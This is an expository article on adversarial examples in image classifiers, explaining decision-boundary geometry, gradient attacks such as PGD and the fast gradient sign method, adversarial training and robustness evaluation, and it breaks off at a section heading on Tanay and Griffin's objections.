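# Adversarial examples and the geometry of neural-network decision boundaries

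## Classifiers, decision boundaries and distance in many dimensions

An adversarial example is an input altered by a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. The input is usually a photograph that a neural network labels correctly. When someone shifts its pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, the network labels it as something else. Researchers have known of the effect in deep networks since 2013 and have not eliminated it. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard for networks built to resist such changes, the ordinary baseline network labels 94.78% of its test images correctly, but it labels none correctly when an attacker may change every pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

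Adversarial examples are of practical interest because cars, face-recognition systems and malware scanners all rely on classifiers. They are also scientifically puzzling, because a classifier can be very good at a task and still be easily fooled by changes that do not fool people. Most proposed explanations are about geometry, specifically where a network's decision boundaries lie in a space with thousands of dimensions and how far they are from ordinary images.

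### Images as points

A computer stores a greyscale picture as a list of brightness values, whole numbers from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Dividing each value by 255 turns a picture with n pixels into n numbers between 0 and 1. These are the coordinates of one point in [0,1]^n, a cube with n dimensions and sides of length 1. A colour picture needs three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, and papers in this field tend to call each of the three values a pixel too.

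Nearly every experiment uses at least one of three collections of labelled images. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *The MNIST Database of handwritten digits*). Each is a 28 by 28 greyscale picture, so n = 784. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes such as cat, frog and truck (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each is a 32 by 32 colour picture, so n = 3,072. ImageNet contains over 15 million images in roughly 22,000 categories, according to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, and the yearly contest built on it used 1,000 of those categories and about 1.2 million training images. Networks usually take ImageNet pictures at 224 by 224 pixels in colour, so n = 150,528.

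Almost none of the cube looks like anything. Pick a point of the CIFAR-10 cube uniformly at random and the result is coloured static.

### Scores, regions and boundaries

A classifier with K classes computes K scores for an image x, g₁(x) to g_K(x), and picks the class with the highest score. Networks commonly pass the scores through a function called softmax, which makes them positive and makes them add up to 1, so they can be read as probabilities. The classifier assigns a class to every point of the cube, even images of pure static, so it divides the whole cube into regions, one for each class. A region need not be connected.

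The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two top-scoring classes tie. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) write the boundary between classes i and j as the set of x where g_i(x) − g_j(x) = 0. Two classes tied for third place also satisfy such an equation, but crossing that tie doesn't change the predicted class. The equation removes one dimension, so the boundary in the 3,072-dimensional CIFAR-10 cube is a surface with 3,071 dimensions.

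Two dimensions are enough to show how distance to a boundary works. If pictures had only two pixels, the cube would be a square. A classifier that answers "light" if the two brightness values add up to more than 1, and "dark" otherwise, has the diagonal line x₁ + x₂ = 1 as its boundary. The picture at (0.3, 0.4) is dark. Brightening only the first pixel moves it to the line over a distance of 0.3. Adding 0.15 to both pixels moves it to the line at (0.45, 0.55), a distance of about 0.21. This is the shortest path, and it meets the line at a right angle. Brightening one pixel and darkening the other by the same amount moves the picture parallel to the line, so the picture never reaches it.

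The gradient gives the direction of that shortest path. The gradient of a quantity is the direction in input space in which the quantity rises fastest, and we can find it by calculating how much a small change to each pixel alone changes the quantity. In the example, the quantity is the sum of the two pixels, and its gradient points along (1, 1), straight at the line. A network's boundary bends, and the gradient at a point describes only the area near that point, so following it once may not lead to the nearest crossing. Still, the gradient takes little computation. Training a network already requires the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's internal parameters, and carrying the same calculation one stage further back gives the gradient with respect to the pixels.

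The loss measures how wrong the network's output is, and training reduces it. The standard choice, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 when p = 0.9 and about 2.3 when p = 0.1.

### The size of a perturbation

Write the change added to an image as δ, the perturbation. "Small" needs a definition, and two dominate the literature. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length:

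‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²).

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.

In the two-pixel example, adding 0.15 to both pixels gives a change with ℓ2 norm 0.21 and ℓ∞ norm 0.15. The maximum size allowed is called the budget, ε. Under an ℓ2 budget the allowed images fill a disc around the original, and under an ℓ∞ budget they fill a square (in more dimensions, a ball and a cube). Neither norm measures how noticeable a change is to people, since shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel can produce a large δ in both norms even though people would hardly notice it. Researchers use these norms because they are simple and because people can't see the changes when the budget is small enough.

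### Where the flat drawing misleads

As in the two-pixel drawing, the shortest path to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it in any number of dimensions. Other intuitions from the drawing fail. For example, a change too small to see on each pixel can still be large overall. In the drawing, a corner of the ℓ∞ square is only 1.41 times as far from the centre as the middle of a side. In 3,072 dimensions the ratio is √3,072, or about 55. Changing every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 therefore gives an ℓ2 length of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74, while the cube that contains all possible images has sides of length 1.

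Whether 1.74 is a long distance depends on how far apart points typically are. As a yardstick, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, use the average squared distance between two uniformly random points in the n-dimensional cube, which is n/6. For CIFAR-10 that is 512, so two such points are typically about 22.6 apart, thirteen times the length of the perturbation. This rule applies to random points in the cube, not to photographs. The distance also varies much less than a two-dimensional drawing suggests. Two random points in a square may be nearly touching or at opposite corners, but in the CIFAR-10 cube the standard deviation of the distance is about 0.24, so nearly every pair is between 22 and 23.5 apart. A related fact, called concentration of measure, is that in many high-dimensional spaces almost every point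 lies near any set that holds half the volume.

In many dimensions, a randomly drawn direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction, whereas in the plane every angle between the two is equally likely. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) set out to make this piece of mathematical folklore precise in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*. *On the distribution of angles between the N shortest vectors* (2010) gives a working rule that the deviation from 90 degrees, in radians, multiplied by √n, approaches a standard bell curve as the number of dimensions n grows. For n = 3,072, the typical deviation is about one degree. About two thirds of random directions therefore fall between 89 and 91 degrees from the fixed one, compared with roughly one in ninety in the plane.

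*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) states the same result in terms of the inner product, which measures how far a step along one direction advances along another. For two random directions of unit length in n dimensions, it is of order 1/√n. A random step of length 1.74 in the CIFAR-10 cube therefore typically advances 0.03 along a target direction, while a step aimed in that direction advances the full 1.74. A random step in the two-dimensional drawing has a decent chance of crossing the decision boundary, but in 3,072 dimensions it moves almost exactly parallel to the boundary.

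The table applies these formulas to all three datasets, with the ℓ∞ budgets that experiments most often use.

| Dataset | n | Usual ℓ∞ budget | ℓ2 length if every pixel changes by the full budget | Distance between two random points | Typical deviation of a random direction from 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 8.4 | 11.4 | 2.0° |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 22.6 | 1.0° |
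| ImageNet | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.1 | 158 | 0.15° |

Unlike the other budgets, the MNIST budget allows an easily visible change of 0.3 to each pixel, but a black-and-white digit stays legible.

Flat pictures of a network's regions can also mislead because many of them are projections of the whole space onto a page. Paiton and colleagues point out that a projection can put distant points in the same spot. A slice through the cube preserves distances but shows only two of the thousands of directions.

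### Finding adversarial examples

If the network assigns an image x to its correct class c, an attack looks for a δ within the budget such that x + δ is still a legal image, with every value between 0 and 1, and the top-scoring class is no longer c. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, such as "truck" for a picture of a frog. Targeted attacks can be more effective, even though their goal is stricter. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that targeting the nine most likely wrong classes in turn beat five untargeted attempts in 35 of 36 comparisons on colour images.

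The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start it at a random point within the budget and then repeat

x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇L) ).

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and α is the step size. Taking the sign moves every pixel by the same amount, in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection Π then moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. On CIFAR-10 the team took 7 steps of 2 units (on the 0 to 255 scale) with a budget ε of 8. Without the projection, a pixel could move 14 units.

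PGD needs access to the network's gradients. An attacker without that access can make adversarial examples for a different network and try them on the target. An adversarial example transfers if it also fools a network trained separately from the one it was made for.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a network on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. For each batch of images, one runs PGD against the network in its current state, replaces the images with the perturbed versions, keeps the correct labels, and updates the parameters to lower the loss on those. The next batch meets a slightly different network, and therefore different perturbations. Mądry and colleagues express the aim as a minimum over a maximum:

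min over θ of the average, over images, of max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y),

where θ stands for the network's parameters and y for the correct label. The attack handles the inner maximum, and training handles the outer minimum. They illustrate it with a drawing much like the two-pixel square. A straight line separates two groups of points without trouble. Draw an ℓ∞ square around each point, though, and the line cuts through some of the squares; a boundary that clears them all has to wind between them.

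The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, against 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. A loss of about this size is typical. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found that the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 networks for the 8/255 budget were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same or similar design. However, the network of Mądry and colleagues kept 50.0% accuracy under 7-step PGD. Its accuracy was higher on transferred examples, at 64.2% when they were made with a separately trained copy and 86.0% when they were made with a network trained only on natural images.

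### Why measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

Ideally, robust accuracy would be the share of test images that a network classifies correctly at every point within the budget. Nobody can check every point, so papers report the share still classified correctly under the strongest attack tried at a given budget. This figure can only err on the high side, because an attack may miss an adversarial example, but any it finds is real.

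The measured accuracy of the same adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network depends on the strength of the attack. It was 56.1% under a single gradient step, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD, and 45.8% under 20 steps. Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that PGD comes close to the worst case. When they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images, the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They acknowledged, however, that there might be isolated points with much higher loss that gradient-based search does not find.

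Croce and Hein tested whether other researchers' networks were as robust as reported. Their AutoAttack combines two self-tuning versions of PGD with an attack that seeks the nearest boundary point and another that searches at random without gradients. It counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, it lowered the reported accuracy under attack from 47.04% to 44.04%. It lowered the published figure for 48 of the 49 non-random defences they examined. The drop was more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases, and one defence fell from 31.4% to zero.

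Some of these failures occurred because the network was extremely confident. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss then becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. One CIFAR-10 network kept 79.67% accuracy against PGD on the cross-entropy loss but only 41.16% against PGD with a different loss, so the first figure overstated its robustness. Dividing all of the network's scores by a constant, which doesn't change its answers, made the ordinary attack work far better.

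AutoAttack also gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. One RobustBench entry scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but 64.20% once testers added perturbations transferred from the network its designers had built it on. Bunzel's comparison ranks another network as the most robust on CIFAR-10, at 75.28%, but its accuracy drops to 73.10% under an attack adapted to it, just below the current leader's 73.71%.

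Researchers can test whether an attack is too weak. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends checking that a larger perturbation budget always yields more successes and that accuracy falls to the level of guessing when the budget is huge. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can exceed 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10's balanced ten-class test set. If the measured accuracy is higher, the attack is broken. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes altering the defence so that adversarial examples certainly exist, then running the original attack to see whether it finds them. Passing these checks makes a robustness figure more credible but does not prove it correct.

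A guarantee of robustness requires a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the answer. For one MNIST network designed with such proofs in mind, Croce and Hein cite a verified lower bound of 93.32% on accuracy at a budget of 0.3, and the network still classified 93.96% of images correctly under their attacks. The true value lies between these figures, which leaves about 64 of the 10,000 test images undecided. Colour images are harder. RobustBench includes a CIFAR-10 network with a proven accuracy of 32.24% and a measured accuracy of 32.64% under attack at a budget of 8/255. This gap is even narrower, but the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

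## 2013: the discovery of adversarial examples

Before 2013, researchers generally assumed that a network that does well on new images is also stable close to its training images. In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) called this assumption smoothness, meaning that if x ≈ y, then generally f(x) ≈ f(y). They described it as the most basic assumption in machine learning but argued that it was insufficient. For example, a cat seen from a new angle is far, in pixel values, from every cat in the training set, so smoothness doesn't help a network recognize it. Researchers debated such distant points and took stability at nearby ones for granted.

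A theorem in *Robustness and Generalization* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) seemed to support this. It showed that a learning algorithm generalises if and only if it is "weakly robust", and the paper listed feed-forward neural networks among its examples of robust algorithms. But weak robustness concerns the average loss over typical samples. A network can satisfy it and still have an error very close to every test image, as long as natural images almost never fall on those errors. The paper's stronger condition covers individual points near the training data, but for a network with d layers it allows the loss to change by up to (αβ)^d times the distance moved, where α limits the total weight feeding into any unit and β limits the steepness of the unit's response. With αβ = 3 and eight layers, that is 6,561 times the distance.

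### Evading spam and malware filters

Computer security researchers had less reason to expect stability, because spammers were already attacking classifiers. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed by Lowd and Meek, fooled spam filters with a few changes that left the message readable. Those filters were linear. Each word had a fixed weight, so a spammer could misspell the words that counted most against the message, or add words that counted in its favour.

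Many hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to fool. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive strategy got only 0.025% of these files past a nonlinear version. They attributed this low success rate to the nonlinearity. Biggio and his co-workers suspected that the attack was designed for the wrong kind of classifier, and that the gradient would show which features to change.

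*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, online copy dated 2017), by Biggio, Corona and colleagues including Šrndić and Laskov, presents an attack on a classifier that gives malicious inputs positive scores and legitimate inputs negative ones. The attack works much like projected gradient descent (PGD), taking small steps against the gradient of the score while staying within a maximum distance of the original input. In a demonstration on MNIST, a linear classifier trained on 100 digits misclassified an altered "3" as a "7", although the image hardly resembled a 7.

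In the main experiment, the inputs were PDF files, described by how often each of about 100 keywords occurred. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to get past a linear classifier. Neural networks seemed much more resistant, but only because their scores were nearly flat far from the boundary, so the gradient was too small to guide the attack. When the team added a term to the attack's objective that drew the malicious file towards known legitimate ones, the attack worked far better on networks too. It worked almost as well when the attacker couldn't see the target classifier and trained a substitute on 100 other files, labelled by querying the target. Biggio and Roli regard this as the first demonstration that adversarial examples transfer.

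The paper also gives a short geometric explanation. Training does little to constrain the score in regions without training samples, so a classifier may label an empty region legitimate. Biggio and colleagues called such regions "blind spots". If they are right, attacks should tend to move inputs away from the data.

### Searching for the nearest wrong answer

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) wanted to understand what image networks had learned. According to Biggio and Roli, they looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter a network's answer and expected to see it affect the object or the background, but the changes were almost invisible. They named the altered images adversarial examples. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, distinguish this work from the earlier attacks on spam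 filters because it required the smallest possible perturbation.

The method starts with a correctly classified image x and a wrong label l. It then looks for the δ that solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = l and x + δ ∈ [0,1]^n.

PGD fixes the budget and looks for an error inside it. Here the error is fixed, and the search is for the shortest way to reach it. The difficulty is that f(x + δ) = l is either true or false, so it has no useful gradient. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalty:

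minimise c·|δ| + loss(x + δ, l) subject to x + δ ∈ [0,1]^n.

The loss is measured against the wrong label, so lowering it makes the network more confident in l. The weight c sets how much length counts against that. When c is small, δ can grow until the network answers l. When c is too large, δ stays short and the answer doesn't change. For each value of c they solved the problem with box-constrained L-BFGS, an optimisation method that uses the last few gradients to estimate how the slope is changing, and so takes better steps than plain gradient descent. "Box-constrained" means that every pixel stays between 0 and 1. They then checked the label and tried another c, looking for the point at which the attack only just succeeds. (The paper calls this the minimum c, but with c multiplying the length, as printed, the shortest perturbation comes from the largest c that still works.)

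This procedure finds the exact answer if the loss is convex, meaning that it has a single valley, as it does for a linear classifier. A network's loss has many valleys, and the search may settle in the wrong one, so the distances reported for networks are upper limits on the true distance to the boundary. The procedure is also slow because every value of c needs a new run, which is one reason the single-step fast gradient sign method of 2014 became popular.

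### How small the changes were

The team measured distortion as √(Σδᵢ²/n), the root-mean-square change per pixel, which for MNIST is the ℓ2 length divided by 28. They attacked six models: three linear classifiers, two small networks with two hidden layers each, and a classifier built on an autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its input). Average distortions of 0.058 to 0.14 were enough to reduce all six to 0% accuracy on the training images. A distortion of 0.058 is an ℓ2 length of 1.6, while two random points in the cube of possible images are typically 11.4 apart.

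Random noise caused far fewer errors than the adversarial changes. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, roughly sixteen times the size of those changes, made the digits barely readable, but 51% of them were still classified correctly.

Higher accuracy did not make the models harder to fool. The two networks had the lowest test errors, 1.64% and 1.54%, but were fooled by distortions of 0.058 and 0.065. A linear classifier with a 20% test error, trained under an extreme penalty on large weights, needed the largest distortion, 0.14. A linear classifier with a light penalty failed at 0.062, about the same distortion as the networks, which is evidence against blaming the complexity of deep networks.

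The effect extended beyond small digits. The team also attacked AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, and made it label a range of pictures "ostrich". Across 64 examples, the distortion averaged 0.0065, or less than 2 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. The team said it had chosen the published pictures at random. Similar changes stopped a car detector from recognising cars. The detector used a network with about a billion parameters, trained without labels on images from YouTube. The team reported finding a close adversarial example for every image it tried.

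### Transfer between networks

The team then tested the adversarial examples made for each MNIST model on the other models. The table shows some of the results as percentages of images misclassified. I put the models' error rates on unaltered training images in the first row because the linear classifier makes mistakes even without an attack.

| Images given to the model | Distortion | Linear, light penalty | Network, 100 + 100 units | Network, 200 + 200 units | Autoencoder |
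|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0 | 6.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Made for linear, light penalty | 0.062 | 100 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Made for linear, extreme penalty | 0.14 | 71.9 | 48.1 | 47 | 34.4 |
| Made for network, 100 + 100 | 0.058 | 28.9 | 100 | 6.6 | 2 |
| Made for network, 200 + 200 | 0.065 | 38.2 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.3 | 15.6 | 5 | 4.3 | 3.1 |

At the smallest distortions, examples made for the larger network fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time, and those made for the smaller network fooled the larger one only 6.6% of the time. Examples with larger distortions transferred much better. Those made for the heavily penalised linear classifier fooled both networks on nearly half the images, while noise twice as large fooled them on about one in twenty.

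All of these models were trained on the same images, so they might have learned the same accidental patterns. To check, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images in half. They trained two networks with different architectures on the first half and one on the second, then made adversarial examples from the test images. At the minimum distortion, about 0.06, examples made for a network trained on one half caused error rates of 5.1% to 8.2% in networks trained on the other. With noise of the same size, error rates were 2.2% to 2.6%, about the same as with no noise. When the team lengthened the perturbations to 0.1 without changing their direction, the error rates across halves rose to between 22% and 50%, while those for noise of that size stayed below 3%.

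Overfitting alone does not easily explain why a perturbation made for one network also harms a network trained on different images. If adversarial examples came only from each network fitting the accidents of its own training images, the two networks' weak directions would be unrelated. In 784 dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, so a perturbation of length 2.8 (a distortion of 0.1) would typically advance only 0.1 along the second network's weak direction and do about as little harm as noise. It did roughly ten to twenty times as much harm as noise, so the two networks must share some of their weak directions.

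Overfitting may still contribute. Adversarial examples transferred poorly between networks trained on different halves at the minimum distortion, partly because a minimal perturbation stops just past the first network's boundary and does not cross the second network's boundary if that lies slightly further out. The two halves also came from the same collection of digits, so the experiment shows that the weakness does not depend on particular training images, but it could still depend on something all MNIST digits share.

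### Rare pockets

Szegedy and colleagues were puzzled that a network could generalise well and yet fail on inputs so close to almost every test image. They tentatively suggested that adversarial inputs form "pockets" that are extremely improbable, so a test set almost never contains one. But the pockets are also dense, "much like the rational numbers", so an adversarial input is always close by. There is a fraction between any two real numbers, but a real number drawn at random from an interval has probability zero of being a fraction.

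The comparison to the rational numbers can't be literally true. A network's scores vary continuously with the pixels, so if a wrong class wins outright at some point, it also wins throughout a small ball around that point, whereas the rational numbers contain no interval. By the same reasoning, a correctly classified image has a small ball of correct answers around it, so the errors can't be dense either. This leaves the weaker claim that small pockets of error, with a tiny but positive volume, lie near almost every image.

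Part of this claim implies that random noise will almost never cause an error, and the MNIST results are consistent with this. But a perfectly flat boundary would give the same result, because random steps run almost parallel to it. The claim's other predictions are more useful for telling the two apart. If the pockets are small and closed, continuing in the adversarial direction should soon restore the correct answer, a slight change of direction should miss the pocket, and the boundary around it should curve sharply. There is also no obvious reason why separately trained networks should have pockets in the same places.

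The experiment with the two halves was already evidence that adversarial examples do not lie in small pockets. When the team scaled up the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1, all of the images still fooled the network they were made for, so the region of error extended well beyond the point where the perturbed images first entered it. Measurements of the boundary from 2015 onwards gave more direct evidence against isolated pockets.

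If the pockets were gaps in the training data, one remedy would be to fill them. The team tried this to improve accuracy on ordinary images, mixing a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial examples into the training of a small MNIST network. Its test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% with a weight penalty alone. The improvement appeared only when the team also perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers.

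### How much a network can amplify a change

Their other proposal treats the network as a chain of layers, each of which may enlarge a perturbation before passing it on. For layer k, let L_k be a number such that

‖φ_k(x) − φ_k(x + δ)‖ ≤ L_k‖δ‖ for every x and δ,

where φ_k(x) is the layer's output. Mathematicians call the smallest such number the layer's Lipschitz constant. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, adds a constant and replaces negative values with zero. The last two operations never push two points further apart, so L_k is at most the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector. For the whole network, the limit is the product L = L₁ × L₂ × … × L_K.

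Szegedy and colleagues calculated upper limits on how much each of AlexNet's eight weighted layers can amplify a change in its input: 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4. Each limit is small, but their product is about 790,000.

If a limit like this is small, it can rule out adversarial examples near an input. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) states that the answer cannot change while the ℓ2 length of δ is below m/(√2·L), where m is the gap between the two highest scores. If AlexNet's gap were 10, the guaranteed distance would be about 0.000009, whereas the perturbations that fooled it had an average length of about 2.5. Brau and colleagues write that the large bounds explain why nearly identical images can receive very different scores. This is a stronger claim than Szegedy and colleagues made in the original paper, where they warned that a large bound permits adversarial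 examples without implying that they exist.

Later work showed that the product can be far larger than the true Lipschitz constant. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for two layers, so no efficient method is known or expected. For networks with only two input dimensions, they could estimate it by checking a grid of points. For one such network with ten layers, the product was 19,248 and the grid estimate was 17.1. The product is exact only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most, which rarely happens in practice.

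*On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports a similar gap for the five convolutional layers of a version of AlexNet. The product of the layers' Lipschitz bounds was about 2,510, but across 500 images, the layers amplified tiny changes by at most a factor of 1.44. The ratio was far smaller among a million random pairs of photographs, where the difference in output never exceeded 0.0073 times the difference in input. The higher sensitivity appears only for small steps in the right direction, which varies from image to image.

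The amplification account therefore implies that a network will have no adversarial examples close to its images if its layers cannot stretch their inputs much and it still separates its classes by a wide margin. Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalising each layer's bound during training. Researchers have since built the limit into the network. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with one to two billion parameters and an overall Lipschitz constant of at most 1, using matrices that rotate vectors without lengthening them. At an ℓ2 distance of 1, their guarantees covered up to 8% more ImageNet images than those of earlier networks of this type.

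The bound limits how much a perturbation can grow inside one network. As "Intriguing properties of neural networks" acknowledged, it does not explain transfer, in which a network trained on different images is sensitive to the same perturbation.

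## From 2014: the linear explanation

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed adversarial examples to networks behaving too much like linear classifiers. They argued that a linear classifier with enough inputs can be vulnerable simply because many tiny changes add up. Salvatore and colleagues describe this as the first theory to trace adversarial examples to excessive linearity. The comparison with rational numbers implies the opposite cause, some extreme irregularity in deep networks.

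### Adding up small changes

A linear classifier computes a score w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, with one weight for each pixel value. A perturbation δ changes the score to w·x + w·δ. Suppose no pixel may move by more than ε. The term wᵢδᵢ is then largest when pixel i moves by the full ε, upwards if its weight is positive and downwards if its weight is negative. Doing this for every pixel gives δ = ε·sign(w), and the score rises by

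w·δ = ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where m is the average size of a weight. The budget ε stays the same however many pixels there are, but the shift in the score grows with n.

A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 input values. If every weight has magnitude 0.01 and the budget is 8/255, a perturbation aligned with the signs of the weights shifts the score by 8/255 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. If each value instead moves up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is 8/255 × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.017. The aligned perturbation has √n times the effect, here about 55 times, although both perturbations have the same L2 and L∞ norms.

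A linear classifier responds to whatever signal in an image lines up with its weights, even if the other signals are much stronger. Goodfellow and colleagues call this "accidental steganography".

### The fast gradient sign method

Networks are not linear, but their designers build them from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) passes positive values through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions of its input. Even S-shaped units spend most of their time in the middle of their range, where the curve is almost straight. If the loss L is close to linear around an image, then

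L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇L·δ,

and the gradient ∇L takes the place of the weights. The same reasoning gives

δ = ε·sign(∇L),

which raises the loss by about ε‖∇L‖₁, where ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the gradient's entries. This is the fast gradient sign method. It needs only one gradient calculation per image. Projected gradient descent (PGD) later repeated the same step with a smaller step size.

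The method also tests the explanation. If the loss bent sharply within the budget, one long straight step would usually end up somewhere unhelpful.

Goodfellow and colleagues first tried the fast gradient sign method on logistic regression, a linear classifier, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The gradient of a linear score points the same way everywhere, so for this classifier the method's single step is the worst possible change of its size. At ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

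The table gives their results for all ten digits, also at ε = 0.25.

| Classifier | Error on fast gradient sign examples | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Maxout network, trained with every pixel moved up or down by ε at random | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Maxout network, trained with uniform noise between −ε and ε | 90.4% | 97.8% |
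| Twelve maxout networks, averaged | 91.1% | not given |
| Generative model | 97.5% | not given |
| Radial basis function network | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Maxout network with adversarial training | 17.9% | 81.4% |

A convolutional maxout network on CIFAR-10 did no better, with an error rate of 87.15% at ε = 0.1 on rescaled pixel values. On ImageNet, a perturbation about the size of the smallest step between pixel values in an 8-bit image changed the prediction of GoogLeNet, a much larger network.

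Two rows of the table count against rival explanations. If adversarial examples came from the quirks of individual networks, averaging twelve networks should have canceled those quirks out, but it hardly helped. The generative model, which learns what digits look like as well as how to label them, misclassified only 0.88% of ordinary digits but nearly all of the adversarial ones.

The radial basis function (RBF) network is the least linear model in the table. Its units respond strongly near a stored centre and hardly at all elsewhere, so its confidence falls as an image moves away from the data. It still misclassified more than half the altered digits, and its main advantage was having almost no confidence in those answers. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deeper networks on this principle, but any model with enough of this behaviour to resist the attack had a high error even on its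 training images. They concluded that models that are easy to train are also easy to perturb.

They also traced the maxout network's scores for one image of a 4 along the fast gradient sign direction. The scores changed almost linearly, and once a wrong class scored higher than the right one, it continued to do so over a wide range of ε. This is evidence against the idea that errors lie in small, closed pockets. One image is weak evidence, but the high success rate of a single crude step across the whole test set also supports this conclusion.

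### Why the same example fools several networks

If only the direction of a perturbation matters, the same perturbation can fool two networks without any coincidence. It fools both if it has a large enough positive inner product with each network's gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed that separately trained networks all resemble the linear classifier one would learn from the same data. Different halves of a training set give nearly the same linear weights, so the networks should have similar weak directions and even make the same mistakes.

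To test this, they made adversarial examples for a maxout network and gave them to a linear classifier and an RBF network. When the linear classifier and the maxout network were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The RBF network and the maxout network did so 54.3% of the time. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the nine other digits, they would agree only 11% of the time. The linear classifier's closer agreement supports the proposal, but the proposal doesn't easily explain the RBF network's 54.3%. The RBF network also matched the linear classifier's answer 53.6% of the time, and Goodfellow and colleagues inferred from this that it has a strong linear component. The agreement could equally mean that some digits look alike to almost any classifier, and they acknowledged that their hypothesis doesn't explain all the shared mistakes.

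### Noise, weight penalties and adversarial training

The coin-toss calculation also predicts that training on random noise will not help. Noise has an average inner product of zero with any fixed direction, so it rarely changes the network's output much. The maxout results support this prediction, with an error rate of 89.4% without noise and 86.2% and 90.4% with the two kinds of noise.

Training on adversarial examples worked much better. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on each original image and the loss on its perturbed version, and the error rate under attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Adversarial training also reduced the test error on ordinary digits, from 1.14% to 0.782% in the larger network they used, averaged over five runs.

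For logistic regression, one can write down exactly what this training does. Let y be +1 or −1 for the two classes, and let b be a constant added to the score. The quantity y(w·x + b) is positive when the answer is right and measures by how much. The worst perturbation within the budget lowers it by ε‖w‖₁, so training minimises the average of

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))).

This resembles adding a penalty on ‖w‖₁ to the loss, but the penalty here is inside the exponential, and it fades for images the classifier gets right by a wide margin, while an ordinary penalty never does. On the maxout network, an ordinary penalty of 0.0025 on the first layer was enough to keep the training error above 5%, and smaller ones did not improve accuracy on test images.

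One result fits the linear account less well. Examples made for the original network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, but examples made from the trained network's own gradient fooled it only 17.9% of the time. If its loss had been close to linear, its own gradient should have produced the most effective examples. Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained against a single-step attack still fail when the attacker takes several steps, even if the total change is no larger.

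### Tanay and Griffin's objections

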